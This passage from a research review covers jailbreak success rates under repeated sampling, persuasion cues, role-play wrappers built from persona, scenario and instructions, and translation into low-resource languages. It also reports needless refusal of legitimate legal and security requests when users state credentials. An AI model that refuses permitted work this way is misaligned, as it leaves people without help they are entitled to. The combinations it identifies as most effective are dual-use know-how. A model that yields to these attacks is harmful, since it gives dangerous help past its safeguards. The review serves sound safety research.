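For large $k$, the last fraction approaches $k^{-\alpha}$. Therefore

$$-\log\text{ASR}_k\approx F(k)\approx\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,k^{-\alpha}.$$

The exponent $b$ is $\alpha$, and the constant $a$ is the ratio of Gamma functions. When $\alpha$ is smaller, more requests have a near-zero chance of success on each attempt, and the success rate rises more slowly with repeated attempts.

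The exact expression is also a product, because of the rule for $\Gamma(x+1)$:

$$F(k)=\prod_{j=0}^{k-1}\frac{\beta+j}{\alpha+\beta+j}.$$

Each factor is the probability that the next attempt fails, given that the previous $j$ have failed. With $\alpha=0.4$ and $\beta=4$, a randomly chosen request succeeds on the first attempt with probability $0.4/4.4$, or 9.1%. If it has already failed 100 times, the chance on the next attempt is $0.4/104.4$, or 0.4%. The chance is lower because a request that has failed 100 times is probably one of the resistant ones; the request's own success probability $p$ is the same on every attempt. Under this distribution, the attack success rate is 41% after 10 attempts, 74% after 100 and 89% after 1,000. If every request had $p=0.091$, the rate would be 61% after 10 attempts and over 99.9% after 100.

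Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use the Beta case to predict the success rate over many attempts from the results of a few. They tested GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the same 159 requests, with three attack methods and two judges. They estimated $\alpha$ from 100 attempts per request, then multiplied the observed failure share by $(100/1000)^\alpha$ to predict the success rate at 1,000 attempts. The predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average.

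The obvious alternative is to put each request's observed success rate into $1-(1-p)^k$. The resulting estimates were off by 12.04 points and were almost always too low. A request with no successes in 100 attempts gets an estimated $p$ of zero, so its predicted chance of success stays at zero however many attempts follow. But a request with a true $p$ of 0.005 has a 61% chance of showing no success in 100 attempts and a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000.

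### The dispute over exponential growth

Two groups disagreed in 2026 about what happens when $k$ becomes large. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, report that the power law holds for plain requests but that adversarial text added to the prompt can change the shape of the curve to

$$F(k)\approx C\,k^{-\nu}e^{-\mu k}.$$

On logarithmic axes, this curve starts nearly straight and then bends sharply downwards when $k$ reaches about $1/\mu$. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* reports the two regimes in Llama and OLMo models, with Mistral-7B as judge. Its abstract reports similar trends for models of 3 to 70 billion parameters, more than one attack method, and both AdvBench and HarmBench requests. Under attack, however, the curve for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct bent strongly, while the curve for a stronger model, which the paper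 calls GPT-Turbo-4.5, stayed close to straight.

Their statistical explanation concerns the most resistant requests. If some requests have $p$ arbitrarily close to zero, the averaging argument gives a power law. If the attack instead raises $p$ to at least some minimum, $p_{\min}$, for every request, then every term in the average contains the factor $(1-p_{\min})^k$, which decays exponentially with rate $\mu=-\log(1-p_{\min})$. The remaining factor still falls as a power of $k$. If the model complies with the most resistant request on 1% of attempts, the exponential factor dominates after about 100 attempts.

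Halder and colleagues add a physical model of why the minimum might rise. It treats possible replies as states of a spin glass, a physical system whose many parts pull on one another in random directions, which gives it many separate clusters of low-energy states. Each sampled reply falls in one of these clusters, some of which count as unsafe. Adversarial text acts like a magnetic field that favours the unsafe clusters. When the field is weak, some prompts remain almost perfectly safe, which gives a power law. No prompts remain that safe under a strong field, and this gives the exponential factor. The model uses replies made of only two symbols so that the mathematics can be solved. It shows that one mechanism could produce both regimes, but it is not evidence that language models contain such clusters.

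Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes both the power law and the explanation of the crossover. The main experiments used 400 AdvBench requests to Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with 10,000 attempts per request in the longest runs. Biroli measured the local exponent, which is the steepness of the curve at a given $k$ on logarithmic axes. Under a true power law it would be constant. For the 7B model it kept rising, with either of two judges:

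| Attempts | 30 | 100 | 300 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian as judge | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| HarmBench classifier as judge | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.65 |

A Beta distribution would also produce some of this drift, because its local exponent is about $\alpha k/(k+\beta)$ and levels off only when $k$ is well above $\beta$. The rise alone therefore doesn't rule out a Beta distribution with a large $\beta$. Biroli provides stronger evidence by fitting several formulas to the first 100 attempts and extrapolating them to 10,000. With Granite Guardian as judge, the Beta method of Feng and colleagues missed the share of unbroken requests by a typical factor of 1.6 on the smaller model and 1.9 on the larger, while Biroli's own formula missed by a factor of about 1.2 on both. Biroli's formula also comes from a physical model, in which a reply must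 cross barriers, and it makes the logarithm of $p$ roughly normally distributed across requests. Such a distribution has fewer requests with $p$ very close to zero than any power law requires, so the exponent keeps rising slowly without levelling off.

Biroli's explanation of the crossover is mostly arithmetic. A real test set has a finite number of requests, $P$, so the failure share is a sum of $P$ exponentials:

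$$F(k)=\frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P}(1-p_i)^k.$$

After enough attempts, the request with the smallest $p_i$ determines the curve, which becomes $(1-p_{\min})^k/P$. This happens on any finite test set in which every request can succeed, whatever the distribution in the wider population of requests. For the 3B model with Granite Guardian as judge, the hardest request began to determine the curve after roughly 100 attempts. Biroli then drew random subsets of the requests and found that the curves for larger subsets departed from the common line later. This pattern is expected if the crossover comes from the size of the test set, and it's hard to explain if the crossover is a fixed property of the model.

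The judge's false positives also accumulate over attempts, just as successes do. On the 20 hardest requests, Granite Guardian flagged about 1.4% of the 3B model's replies as harmful. A person read 97 of these replies that only Granite Guardian had flagged and found two that were harmful. If the judge wrongly flagged 1.4% of replies, a model that never complied would still appear to have failed on 76% of such requests after 100 attempts. So the judge's mistakes largely determine the minimum in that data. With the stricter HarmBench classifier, the crossover did not appear within 10,000 attempts, and Biroli predicts it at about 20,000.

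Adding requests to the test set and seeing whether the crossover moves can help determine whether it reflects a true minimum $p_i$ in the population or only the smallest $p_i$ in the sample (the finite-size explanation). A curve from one finite test set can't distinguish the two because both produce the same exponential ending. Comparing plain and attacked prompts can't either, because an attack that raises $p_i$ for the hardest requests would make the exponential ending observable under both explanations. The crossover moved in Biroli's data, but Biroli tested only open models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, and Biroli's formula excludes attacks that improve a prompt step by step, which is the kind Halder and colleagues used. The finite-size explanation is simpler and should be the default until someone repeats the subset test on prompts with adversarial text.

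### Comparing features of prompts

A feature that raises $p$ can look more or less important depending on $k$. Suppose it doubles $p$ from 0.01 to 0.02 for every request. With one attempt, the difference is 1 percentage point and the odds ratio is about 2. With 100 attempts, the success rates are 63% and 87%, a difference of 23 points and an odds ratio of 3.8. With 1,000 attempts, both rates are practically 100%, so the difference is close to zero.

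The ranking of two methods can also change with the number of attempts. When Feng and colleagues tested GPT-4.1-mini, one method had the higher success rate on a single attempt, but another had overtaken it by 15 attempts. At 1,000 attempts, the rates were 75% for the first and 93% for the second. A ranking therefore needs a stated $k$, and search budgets in multi-turn tests matter for the same reason.

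A feature can also raise the success rate over many attempts without changing the average $p$ at all, by making the attempts more varied. Imagine that half the possible wordings of a request never work and the other half work 20% of the time. One attempt with a randomly chosen wording succeeds with probability 10%. Ten attempts with the same wording succeed with probability $\tfrac12(1-0.8^{10})$, or 45%, because half the time the wording is one that never works. Ten attempts with a new random wording each time succeed with probability $1-0.9^{10}$, or 65%. In general, with $p_a$ for the success probability of wording $a$ and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over wordings,

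$$\mathbb{E}\left[(1-p_a)^k\right]\ \ge\ \left(1-\mathbb{E}[p_a]\right)^k.$$

The left side is the probability that $k$ attempts with one wording all fail, and the right side is the probability that $k$ attempts all fail with a new wording each time. For two attempts, the two sides differ by the variance of $p_a$.

The gap can be large. For a typical request to Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, Biroli's fitted distribution has an average $p$ of 4.9%, as scored by Granite Guardian. That distribution implies a success rate of about 66% for 100 replies to one version of the prompt and 99% for one reply to each of 100 versions. The average probability of compliance per attempt is the same in both cases, so the difference is not evidence that varying the prompt weakens refusal.

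A study that reports only whether each request ever succeeded, with no fixed $k$, can't separate a higher $p$ from more attempts or more varied ones. Researchers can avoid the problem by publishing, for each request, the number of attempts $n$ and the number of successes $c$, and by saying whether the wording stayed the same. Anyone can then estimate the success rate for any $k$ up to $n$ as

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k},$$

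which is one minus the share of all possible sets of $k$ attempts that contain no success. With one success in 100 attempts, the estimate for $k=10$ is 10%. This estimator, which Schaeffer and colleagues also use, is unbiased as long as the number of attempts is fixed in advance. It doesn't suit experiments that stop at the first success, and beyond $k=n$ any figure depends on an assumed distribution such as the Beta.

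## Experiments on persuasion, claimed identity and role-play

Researchers have also held the number of attempts equal and varied the ordinary-language context people add to a request, such as an appeal to authority, a claim to be a lawyer, or an invented job for the model.

### A persuasion experiment with 126,000 conversations

The psychologist Robert Cialdini sorts persuasion into seven principles. People tend to defer to experts (authority), stay consistent with what they have already agreed to (commitment), help those who praise them (liking), return favours (reciprocity), act when an opportunity is about to vanish (scarcity), copy others (social proof) and favour their own group (unity). Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, including Cialdini, tested whether cues for these principles also make language models comply in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*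 (*PNAS*, May 2026). They used GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, all with reasoning switched on. These are small models, and newer generations have since replaced them.

In every conversation, Meincke and colleagues asked the model how to make a regulated substance. They started from the US drug schedules and a federal list of regulated chemicals, grouped the substances by type and ran a short trial on each one. From the substances that the models sometimes refused and sometimes answered, they chose one from each of six groups: steroids, opioids, stimulants, barbiturates, benzodiazepines and precursor chemicals. As with Jordan's "movable" prompts, the results may not extend to requests that models always refuse.

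For each principle, the team wrote one prompt that used it and a control of similar length, tone and context. They ran 500 conversations for every combination of model, substance, principle and prompt version:

$$3\times6\times7\times2\times500=126{,}000.$$

A judge model scored each reply as a refusal, a partial answer that left out details such as quantities, or a full procedure. *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails* (Dolan, 2026), a news article that includes interviews with the authors, describes the published rates as compliance "in some capacity", so they appear to include partial answers. Human raters checked only 70 replies, a small sample for such a large experiment, and their scores had a correlation of about 0.73 with the judge's. But the same judge scored both versions of each prompt. If its true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) were the same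 for both versions, the measured difference equals the true difference multiplied by $\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}$, so the judge's mistakes would have made persuasion look less effective than it was.

Persuasion raised overall compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%. Compliance rose in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant. The rates for each principle in the table below pool 18,000 conversations across the three models and six substances. The gains and odds ratios are calculated from the rounded rates. The last column gives results for one request from an earlier pilot on GPT-4o mini.

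| Principle | Control | With the principle | Gain (points) | Odds ratio | 2025 pilot, insult request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 25% | 35% | 10 | 1.62 | 32% to 72% |
| Commitment | 47% | 83% | 36 | 5.51 | 19% to 100% |
| Liking | 19% | 26% | 7 | 1.50 | 28% to 50% |
| Reciprocity | 24% | 31% | 7 | 1.42 | 12% to 23% |
| Scarcity | 54% | 63% | 9 | 1.45 | 13% to 85% |
| Social proof | 57% | 76% | 19 | 2.39 | 90% to 96% |
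| Unity | 23% | 45% | 22 | 2.74 | 2% to 47% |

Scarcity gained nine percentage points and liking seven, so scarcity looks stronger. The odds ratios give the opposite order:

$$\text{OR}_{\text{scarcity}}=\frac{63/37}{54/46}\approx1.45,\qquad \text{OR}_{\text{liking}}=\frac{26/74}{19/81}\approx1.50.$$

Scarcity gained more percentage points than liking because its control rate was near 50%, where a given change in the odds adds the most points. It is uncertain which had the larger odds ratio, because the published rates are rounded to whole percentages. The odds ratio could be anywhere from about 1.41 to 1.59 for liking and from 1.39 to 1.51 for scarcity.

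Some individual cells also show much larger effects than the pooled figures. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, reports that Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance with the steroid request rose from 6% to 66% with the unity cue, an odds ratio of about 30. Averaging compliance rates over cells with different baselines pulls the odds ratio towards 1, even if the ratio is the same in every cell. Suppose persuasion raises compliance from 5% to 13.6% for one substance and from 80% to 92.3% for another. The odds ratio is 3 for both, but the average rates are 42.5% and 53%, which give an odds ratio of 1.5. This may explain why the magazine writes that persuasion more than doubled the odds, although the overall rates give an odds ratio of 1.93. An analysis that adjusted for model and substance could well give a figure above 2.

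The pilot had found a much larger effect. In *Call Me A Jerk*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) ran 28,000 conversations with GPT-4o mini, asking it either to insult the user or to explain how to make a restricted substance. Compliance rose from 33% to 72%. They report the control rate for commitment on the insult request as 19% in one place and 10% in another. According to Dolan, compliance also rose in a further 98,000 conversations with other insults and compounds.

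The gain fell from 39 points in the pilot to 16 in the main study, but this doesn't measure how much reasoning protects a model, because the later study used different models, harder requests, new prompts and a finer scoring scale. Meincke and Shapiro also told Dolan that they had to make the cues less conspicuous because "compliance rates plummet" when a newer model detects a persuasion attempt. The 16-point gain therefore came from prompts already adjusted to work on models like these. More conspicuous cues would probably have produced a smaller gain, or even lowered compliance.

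### Why the results don't rank the principles

Meincke and colleagues warn against treating their results as a general ranking of the principles, because the effects varied considerably with how each prompt worded its principle. Wording also mattered in the controls, which were not meant to persuade. In all seven, the same three models were asked for the same six substances, but compliance ranged from 19% to 57%, a 38-point spread that is larger than the effect of any principle.

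Some controls contained cues of their own. The control for social proof presented the topic as ordinary university coursework and had the highest compliance rate of any control. The control for commitment, judging by the published example, was just the question, which makes it the closest thing in the study to a direct request. Models complied with it 47% of the time. Four of the seven persuasive prompts (authority, liking, reciprocity and unity) had lower compliance rates than this control. Each had a higher rate than its own control, but the scene or story that both versions shared seems to have made models less likely to comply.

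The design has only one pair of prompts per principle, so it can't separate the strength of social proof, for example, from the strength of one way of expressing it. The large number of conversations doesn't solve this problem because it only reduces sampling error, which is around 1.5 points with about 9,000 replies in each half of a comparison. To rank the principles, researchers would need many independently written pairs for each and would have to treat the pair as the unit of analysis, just as a bootstrap over requests keeps all replies to one request together.

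The order of the principles changed with the prompts and models. Scarcity had the second-largest gain in the pilot's insult request but only the fifth-largest in the main study. Social proof rose from last to third, partly because its control rate in the pilot was already 90%, leaving little room for a gain. *Uncovering the Persuasive Fingerprint of LLMs in Jailbreaking Attacks* (2025) found another order across open models, with scarcity first, social proof close behind and reciprocity last. The order also differed between those models. Authority was the weakest principle for Llama 3 but among the strongest for Gemma and Phi-4, and unity came first only for DeepSeek.

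Commitment produces the largest increase in compliance in both Wharton studies, but this comparison isn't like-for-like either. The commitment prompts add an earlier turn in which the model answers an easier, related request, so the conversation is longer and already contains an example of compliance. Experiments on earlier turns can separate these effects.

### Who the user claims to be

The authority prompts in the *PNAS* study put a respected expert into an imaginary scene. Real users more often claim authority of their own, and several models are more likely to refuse when they do.

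In *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026) gave four small open models 1,000 harmless prompts on sensitive subjects such as violence and illegal acts. Each prompt appeared either alone or after a sentence in which the user claimed to be a defence lawyer or a legal adviser to a national supreme court. Both claims significantly raised refusal in Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 4 E4B and Apertus 8B, and the supreme-court claim had the larger effect on average. Across the study, the increases ranged from twofold to twentyfold. Gemma and Apertus refused more often after a claim of legal authority than after a known jailbreak prefix. Qwen 3 8B refused only 21 of the 1,000 prompts when the user made no claim, and adding a claim made little difference.

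The effect also appeared when Kucherenko and colleagues asked the models to extract information from 1,652 paragraphs of real Swiss criminal judgments. In English, the supreme-court claim raised Llama's refusals from 18.8% to 69.0%, while Gemma and Qwen 3 refused almost nothing with or without it. Apertus's refusals rose from 1.1% to 19.3% in French but only from 0.8% to 2.5% in German, so a single figure for the effect of claiming to be a legal professional would be misleading even for one model.

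Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, report a similar pattern in computer security. They studied 2,390 prompts from a student competition in which teams defend live systems, so every request was legitimate. The replies came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, all released in 2024. The models refused 21.8% of prompts in which the user mentioned being authorised or taking part in the competition, and 11.6% of the others. Among prompts containing words associated with attacks, they refused 50.0% of those with such a mention and 28.7% of those without.

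Students chose when to mention authorisation, and may have done so when the task looked more suspicious. To check this, Campbell and colleagues removed the claims and reran the tasks, and the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This suggests that the claim causes most of the difference. But they describe rewriting the refused prompts. If they reran only those, the overall refusal rate could not have risen, and some refusals would have turned into answers by chance. A better test would rerun every prompt both with and without the claim.

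They suggest that an honest justification might count against a user because it marks the request as sensitive, or because the models have learned that jailbreaks often contain false claims of authority. These experiments don't show which explanation is right. They also used only legitimate requests, so they measure needless refusal, not how the same claims would affect harmful requests. On harmful biomedical requests, *BioDisclose* (2026) found that an academic framing produced the highest average disclosure across five systems, though other framings worked better on some of them. Institutional language can evidently raise or lower compliance, depending on the request and the model.

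#### Stated purpose

What a user says about the purpose of a request can also affect whether models refuse it. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) asked models to implement experiments, including one called the Distress Rig. When the user said that this experiment was not for research, the share of requests that Claude refused, or implemented only after removing the harmful part, rose from 15–17% to 51%. For Kimi, a Chinese model, it rose from 13–18% to 55%. The lower figures include a plain version that gave no research purpose, so the increase seems to come from the explicit denial of a research purpose rather than the lack of a stated one.

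Ordinary motives had smaller effects. In *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests and What to Do About It?*, Meguimtsop and Acuna (2026) rewrote requests for help with scientific misconduct, changing one feature at a time, and tested them on eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The refusal rate varied between 55% and 63% depending on whether the user stated a personal stake. It varied between 41% and 44.2% depending on the stated goal, a difference that could be due to chance.

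Refusal also doesn't always rise with the user's apparent guilt. *SciIntBench* (2026), which introduced the requests that Meguimtsop and Acuna used, sorts them by intent. Among the most openly worded requests, models refused 90.5% from apparently naive users, 71.6% from users taking a deliberate shortcut, and 76.2% from users set on misconduct. The three groups contain different research scenarios, so intent may not be the only reason for the gap. If it is, models refuse naive users most often even though they should refuse them least.

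#### Personal characteristics

Details unrelated to harm can also affect how often models refuse. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) put short user biographies before political questions. Llama 4 Scout refused 13.5% of the questions when the biography suggested the user was conservative, compared with 3.1% for the contrasting group. Some recent models also refused fairly often, including Claude Haiku 5.5 at 17.9%, while GPT-6 Luna refused 2.4%.

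*Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (2026) varied the stated identity of the person telling a joke about a particular group. Naming a blind speaker lowered refusal rates by 15.6 points on average, while Claude's refusal rate rose by 20 points when a straight speaker joked about bisexual people. These results concern fairness more than dangerous content, but they show that the speaker's identity can affect refusal even when the subject stays the same.

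Some earlier reports may have exaggerated such effects. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) tested 15 demographic personas on 16 models with harmless tasks and found that the personas affected refusal less in more capable models.

### Role-play, piece by piece

Chowdhury and colleagues tested which parts of role-play matter by writing four wrappers, set in academic threat analysis, military intelligence, a security exercise and historical case analysis. They divided each wrapper into a persona with an assignment, a scenario that introduces the request, and closing instructions on task, rules and format. They then ran every combination on 257 requests from AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, and 200 from HarmBench.

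The table gives average results for Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B, all released in 2024. "Other" covers replies that neither refuse nor give real help with the harmful aim, such as safe discussion or irrelevant text.

| Pieces around the request | Harmful compliance | Refusal | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 78.0% | 8.1% |
| Persona | 17.7% | 73.3% | 9.0% |
| Scenario | 19.3% | 64.0% | 16.7% |
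| Instructions | 26.4% | 64.6% | 9.0% |
| Persona and scenario | 50.5% | 23.6% | 25.8% |
| Persona and instructions | 50.9% | 40.3% | 8.8% |
| Scenario and instructions | 65.8% | 23.7% | 10.5% |
| All three | 80.2% | 4.4% | 15.4% |

One piece alone raises harmful compliance by 4 to 13 points, any two together raise it by 37 to 52, and all three raise it by 66. Testing each piece only on its own would have suggested that role-play has little effect.

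Two prompts with the same refusal rate can differ in how often they lead to harmful help. Models refused about 24% of requests whether the prompt combined a scenario with a persona or with instructions. But harmful compliance was 15 percentage points higher with the instructions, and fewer replies fell in the "other" column. When a model doesn't refuse, the instructions seem to make it more likely to give a usable answer.

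#### How the pieces interact

Chowdhury and colleagues also tested a fourth model, Qwen3-14B. Averaged over all four models, adding the scenario to the instructions raised harmful compliance by 38.4 points, and adding the instructions to the scenario raised it by 53.7 points. These increases can't be added together because both changes produce the same prompt, containing the scenario and the instructions. Adding the persona to that prompt raised compliance by another 12.4 points.

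Two features interact when the effect of one depends on whether the other is present. Let $C_S$, $C_I$ and $C_{SI}$ be harmful compliance with the scenario, with the instructions and with both, and let $C_0$ be compliance with the bare request. The interaction is

$$(C_{SI}-C_I)-(C_S-C_0)=35.0\text{ points}.$$

The first bracket is 38.4, so the scenario alone must have added only about 3.4 points. By the same reasoning, the instructions alone added $53.7-35.0=18.7$ points. If the two effects were additive, the scenario and instructions together would have raised compliance by about 22 points. They raised it by 57, and the extra 35 points appear only when both are present.

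With the persona already in the prompt, the interaction between the scenario and the instructions was −9.2 points. This fits the pattern in the table, where one piece alone does little and adding a second makes a large difference. When the persona is present, either the scenario or the instructions can be that second piece, so neither depends on the other any more. Compliance also can't exceed 100%, which leaves less room for the last piece to raise it.

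The ceiling is only part of the explanation, as odds ratios from the three-model averages show. Without the persona, the scenario multiplies the odds of harmful compliance by about 1.5 without the instructions and 5.4 with them. With the persona, the corresponding figures are about 4.7 and 3.9. On this scale, adding the persona removes most of the strong interaction between the scenario and the instructions.

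The 95% interval for the 35-point interaction is 32.9 to 37.0, but it was calculated as if the judge's labels were all correct. The judge marked 9,302 of the 58,496 replies as uncertain, including 8,001 that it had scored as harmful compliance. Chowdhury and colleagues worked out what would happen if every uncertain or "other" label were wrong in the least favourable direction. Adding the scenario to the instructions would still raise harmful compliance by at least 9.9 points, and adding the instructions to the scenario would raise it by at least 17.9. The interaction, however, could be anywhere from −10.2 to 64.4 points, and the persona's extra contribution could also be negative. Such extreme labelling errors are unlikely, but nobody has checked a representative sample of these labels by hand. The effects of adding the scenario and adding the instructions are therefore much better established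 than the interaction or the effect of the persona.

#### The missing system message

Chowdhury and colleagues also report a more striking comparison from a separate set of replies. Refusal rates ranged from 41.0% to 99.4% on plain requests, depending on the model and benchmark, and fell to between 0% and 10.4% under role-play, averaged over the four wrappers. For Llama and the two Qwen models, however, the plain prompts came with a short, generic system message and the wrapped prompts did not, so role-play was not the only difference between them.

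The missing system message probably explains little of the fall in refusals. Gemma's chat template has no place for a system message, so Gemma had none in either condition, yet its refusals on AdvBench still fell from 52.7% to 4.2%. The experiment with all eight combinations gives a better estimate of the effect of role-play because it kept the system message policy fixed throughout. In that experiment, the full wrapper reduced average refusal in the first three models from 78.0% to 4.4%.

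On both benchmarks, the first three models refused at most 1.5% of requests in the academic wrapper but between 12.7% and 21.0% in the historical one. Qwen3-14B refused none in any wrapper. Switching on its reasoning mode lowered harmful compliance under role-play from 97.4% to 91.6% on AdvBench, but only from 88.9% to 88.6% on HarmBench. As in the persuasion study, reasoning before answering didn't remove the effect.

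A persona's effect on refusal also depends on what the persona is supposed to care about. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) gave a model the role of a safety monitor, and its refusal of jailbreak prompts from JailbreakBench rose from 53.2% to 70.9%. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) found that, early in a conversation, models with an assigned persona answered more harmful questions than models without one, but also refused more harmless ones. Over a long conversation, their refusal of harmful questions moved back towards the level of models without a persona.

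### Learned social habits or a changed reading of the task

Meincke and colleagues call the behaviour in their study "parahuman". Human writing is full of people who defer to experts, return favours and help their own group, so a model trained to predict that writing may learn to comply when a prompt contains similar persuasive cues. Fine-tuning then rewards replies that people find polite and cooperative, which could strengthen this tendency.

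A simpler explanation is that many of the cues change the apparent purpose of the request. A question about drug synthesis looks more like coursework if the user says other students are asking it, and less suspicious if it comes from a relative instead of a stranger. A model that estimates the likely purpose of a request could respond to these cues without having learned anything about social pressure.

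The results for individual principles fit this second explanation fairly well. In the published examples, the reciprocity prompts differ only in how much effort the user has put into a set of notes, and the liking prompts differ only in whether the user praises the model. Neither difference indicates whether the request is harmless, and each raised compliance by seven points. Scarcity, which adds time pressure, raised it by nine. Social proof and unity, which can change the apparent purpose or the requester's trustworthiness, raised it by 19 and 22 points respectively. Seven pairs of prompts are too few to establish a pattern, but these results suggest that purely social cues have a real, modest effect and that the larger increases come partly from something else.

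Some further evidence suggests that models follow human social habits. Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan that models were more likely to do something if a survey of people recommended it, while a survey of AIs had no effect. The two survey claims have the same form, so the difference must come from what the model associates with people and with AIs, though it might still treat a human survey as better evidence of what is acceptable. In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026), one model asked another for unsafe content, and the second complied more when it had the lower status, as people do. Some of the requests in the test set are mild, such as asking for a dirty joke.

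In the studies of claimed identity, several models refused more often when the user claimed to be a lawyer or part of an authorised security team. If models had simply learned a general habit of deferring to credentials, these claims should have made them more likely to help. Safety training may have overridden that habit by teaching those models to associate such claims with jailbreaks. But an explanation that allows for both effects doesn't predict whether a given cue will raise or lower compliance.

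A prompt may change how a model interprets the task without stopping it from recognising the harm. Meguimtsop and Acuna asked eight models whether carrying out each request would be misconduct, and separately gave them the requests themselves. For the most indirectly worded requests, the models identified 91% as misconduct but refused only 33%. They complied with 66% of the ones they had identified. When the researchers turned instructions into questions about whether the action was acceptable, refusal rose from 52% to 88%. This suggests that models apply what they know about misconduct more readily when judging an action than when producing a document, although the rewording also changes what the user is asking for, so it doesn't test framing alone. A model that recognises misconduct in a separate conversation also may not recognise it while writing the document.

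Role-play may work in a similar way. In Chowdhury and colleagues' wrappers, two pieces together may make a prompt look like a professional writing assignment, while one piece alone leaves it looking like a harmful request with superficial additions. That would explain the interaction, but the behavioural results don't test it directly, and their measurements inside the models are separate evidence. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) reports that models were more likely to comply when their reasoning treated a prompt as a test of their capabilities than when it treated it as a test of safety. This is a correlation, since some other feature of the prompt could cause both the interpretation and the compliance.

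A design like the one for role-play could distinguish between the explanations for persuasion. Researchers would combine each social cue with an explicit statement of the request's purpose and test all the combinations. A cue that works by changing the apparent purpose should lose most of its effect when the prompt states the purpose, while a cue that works through learned social habits should keep its effect.

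## Comparisons of language, style and the kind of answer requested

Researchers have translated harmful requests, put them in the past tense and rewritten them as verse, while trying to keep the meaning fixed. Unlike role-play wrappers, these methods change the wording of the request itself. The experiments are directly relevant to mismatched generalisation, the idea that models understand many forms of text in which safety training never taught them to refuse.

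That idea doesn't settle what goes wrong when a model complies. The model might not recognise the harm in a request that takes an unfamiliar form. Or it might recognise the harm and answer anyway, because it learned to refuse only harm that comes in familiar forms. A model may also understand too little of the request to recognise the harm or answer, as happened when Wei and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo requests in Base64 in 2023. GPT-4 could read the encoding and sometimes complied, but that doesn't show whether it recognised the harm. Both models are old, so these results are weak evidence of how current models handle encoded requests.

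### Languages with little training data

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) tested three open models from 2024 (Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B) in 23 languages, with 572 harmful and 500 harmless prompts in each language. It grouped the languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. The models refused 87.9% of the harmful prompts in the ten best-represented languages, 78.9% in the middle seven, and 43.9% in the bottom six, which included Swahili, Khmer and Yoruba. Gemma's refusal rate fell from 94.5% in the top group to 70.3% in the bottom group, and Qwen's from 85.6% to 28.8%.

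*LSR* (2026), a benchmark for four West African languages, reports that refusal fell from about 90% in English to between 35% and 55% in those languages. It phrases requests as a native speaker might, so clumsy translation probably doesn't fully explain the drop.

However, a model that refuses less often does not necessarily comply more often. Aziz and colleagues' judge labelled replies only as refusals or not, so a confused reply in Khmer would count as a failure to refuse. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy also measured understanding in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026). They gave ten models a tool for fetching web pages, and paired each of 296 harmful requests with the address of a page that would help with it. The model chose whether to fetch the page and, if it did, read it and wrote a reply. Only the language of the request changed, while the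 page stayed in English.

The table shows the results in per cent. The low-resource languages are Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole. The commercial models, all from 2025, are Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1.

| Outcome and language of the request | Four open models, 3–14B | Two open models, 27–31B | Four commercial models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetched the page, English | 61.7 | 33.1 | 39.1 |
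| Fetched the page, Chinese and Hindi | 75.6 | 41.0 | 43.7 |
| Fetched the page, low-resource | 92.1 | 39.9 | 70.9 |
| Harmful reply after fetching, English | 64.3 | 56.0 | 46.5 |
| Harmful reply after fetching, Chinese and Hindi | 58.4 | 64.2 | 67.2 |
| Harmful reply after fetching, low-resource | 52.7 | 62.8 | 60.7 |

The rates are high even in English, probably because the models had helpful material available when they replied, so these rates don't carry over to ordinary chat. For the commercial models, the share of harmful requests that led to both a fetched page and a harmful reply rose from 17.7% in English to between 28.2% and 55.3% in the other languages. A general increase in tool use doesn't explain this rise, because the same four models fetched pages for about 95% of harmless requests in both English and Igbo, while the share of harmful requests for which they fetched pages rose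 from 39.1% in English to 73.3% in Igbo.

Outside English, the small open models fetched more pages, but a smaller share of the replies that followed were harmful. They fetched so many more that the share of all requests ending in a harmful reply still rose significantly in Hindi, Swahili and Haitian Creole. To find out why the replies became less harmful, Nawal and colleagues ran a separate test without the tool, asking each model to summarise the aim of each request in English and label its intent. The small models could state the aim of 99.2% of the English requests but only 10.0% to 48.4% of those in the low-resource languages. Excluding requests about copyright, their rate of harmful replies to requests they understood was about the same in English (67.9%) as in the low-resource languages (71.0%). For requests they didn't understand, the rate fell from 63.8% in English to 53.7% in the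 low-resource languages. An automated check classed 70.1% of their harmless replies in English as real refusals but only 23.3% of those in Lao, and most of the rest were unusable.

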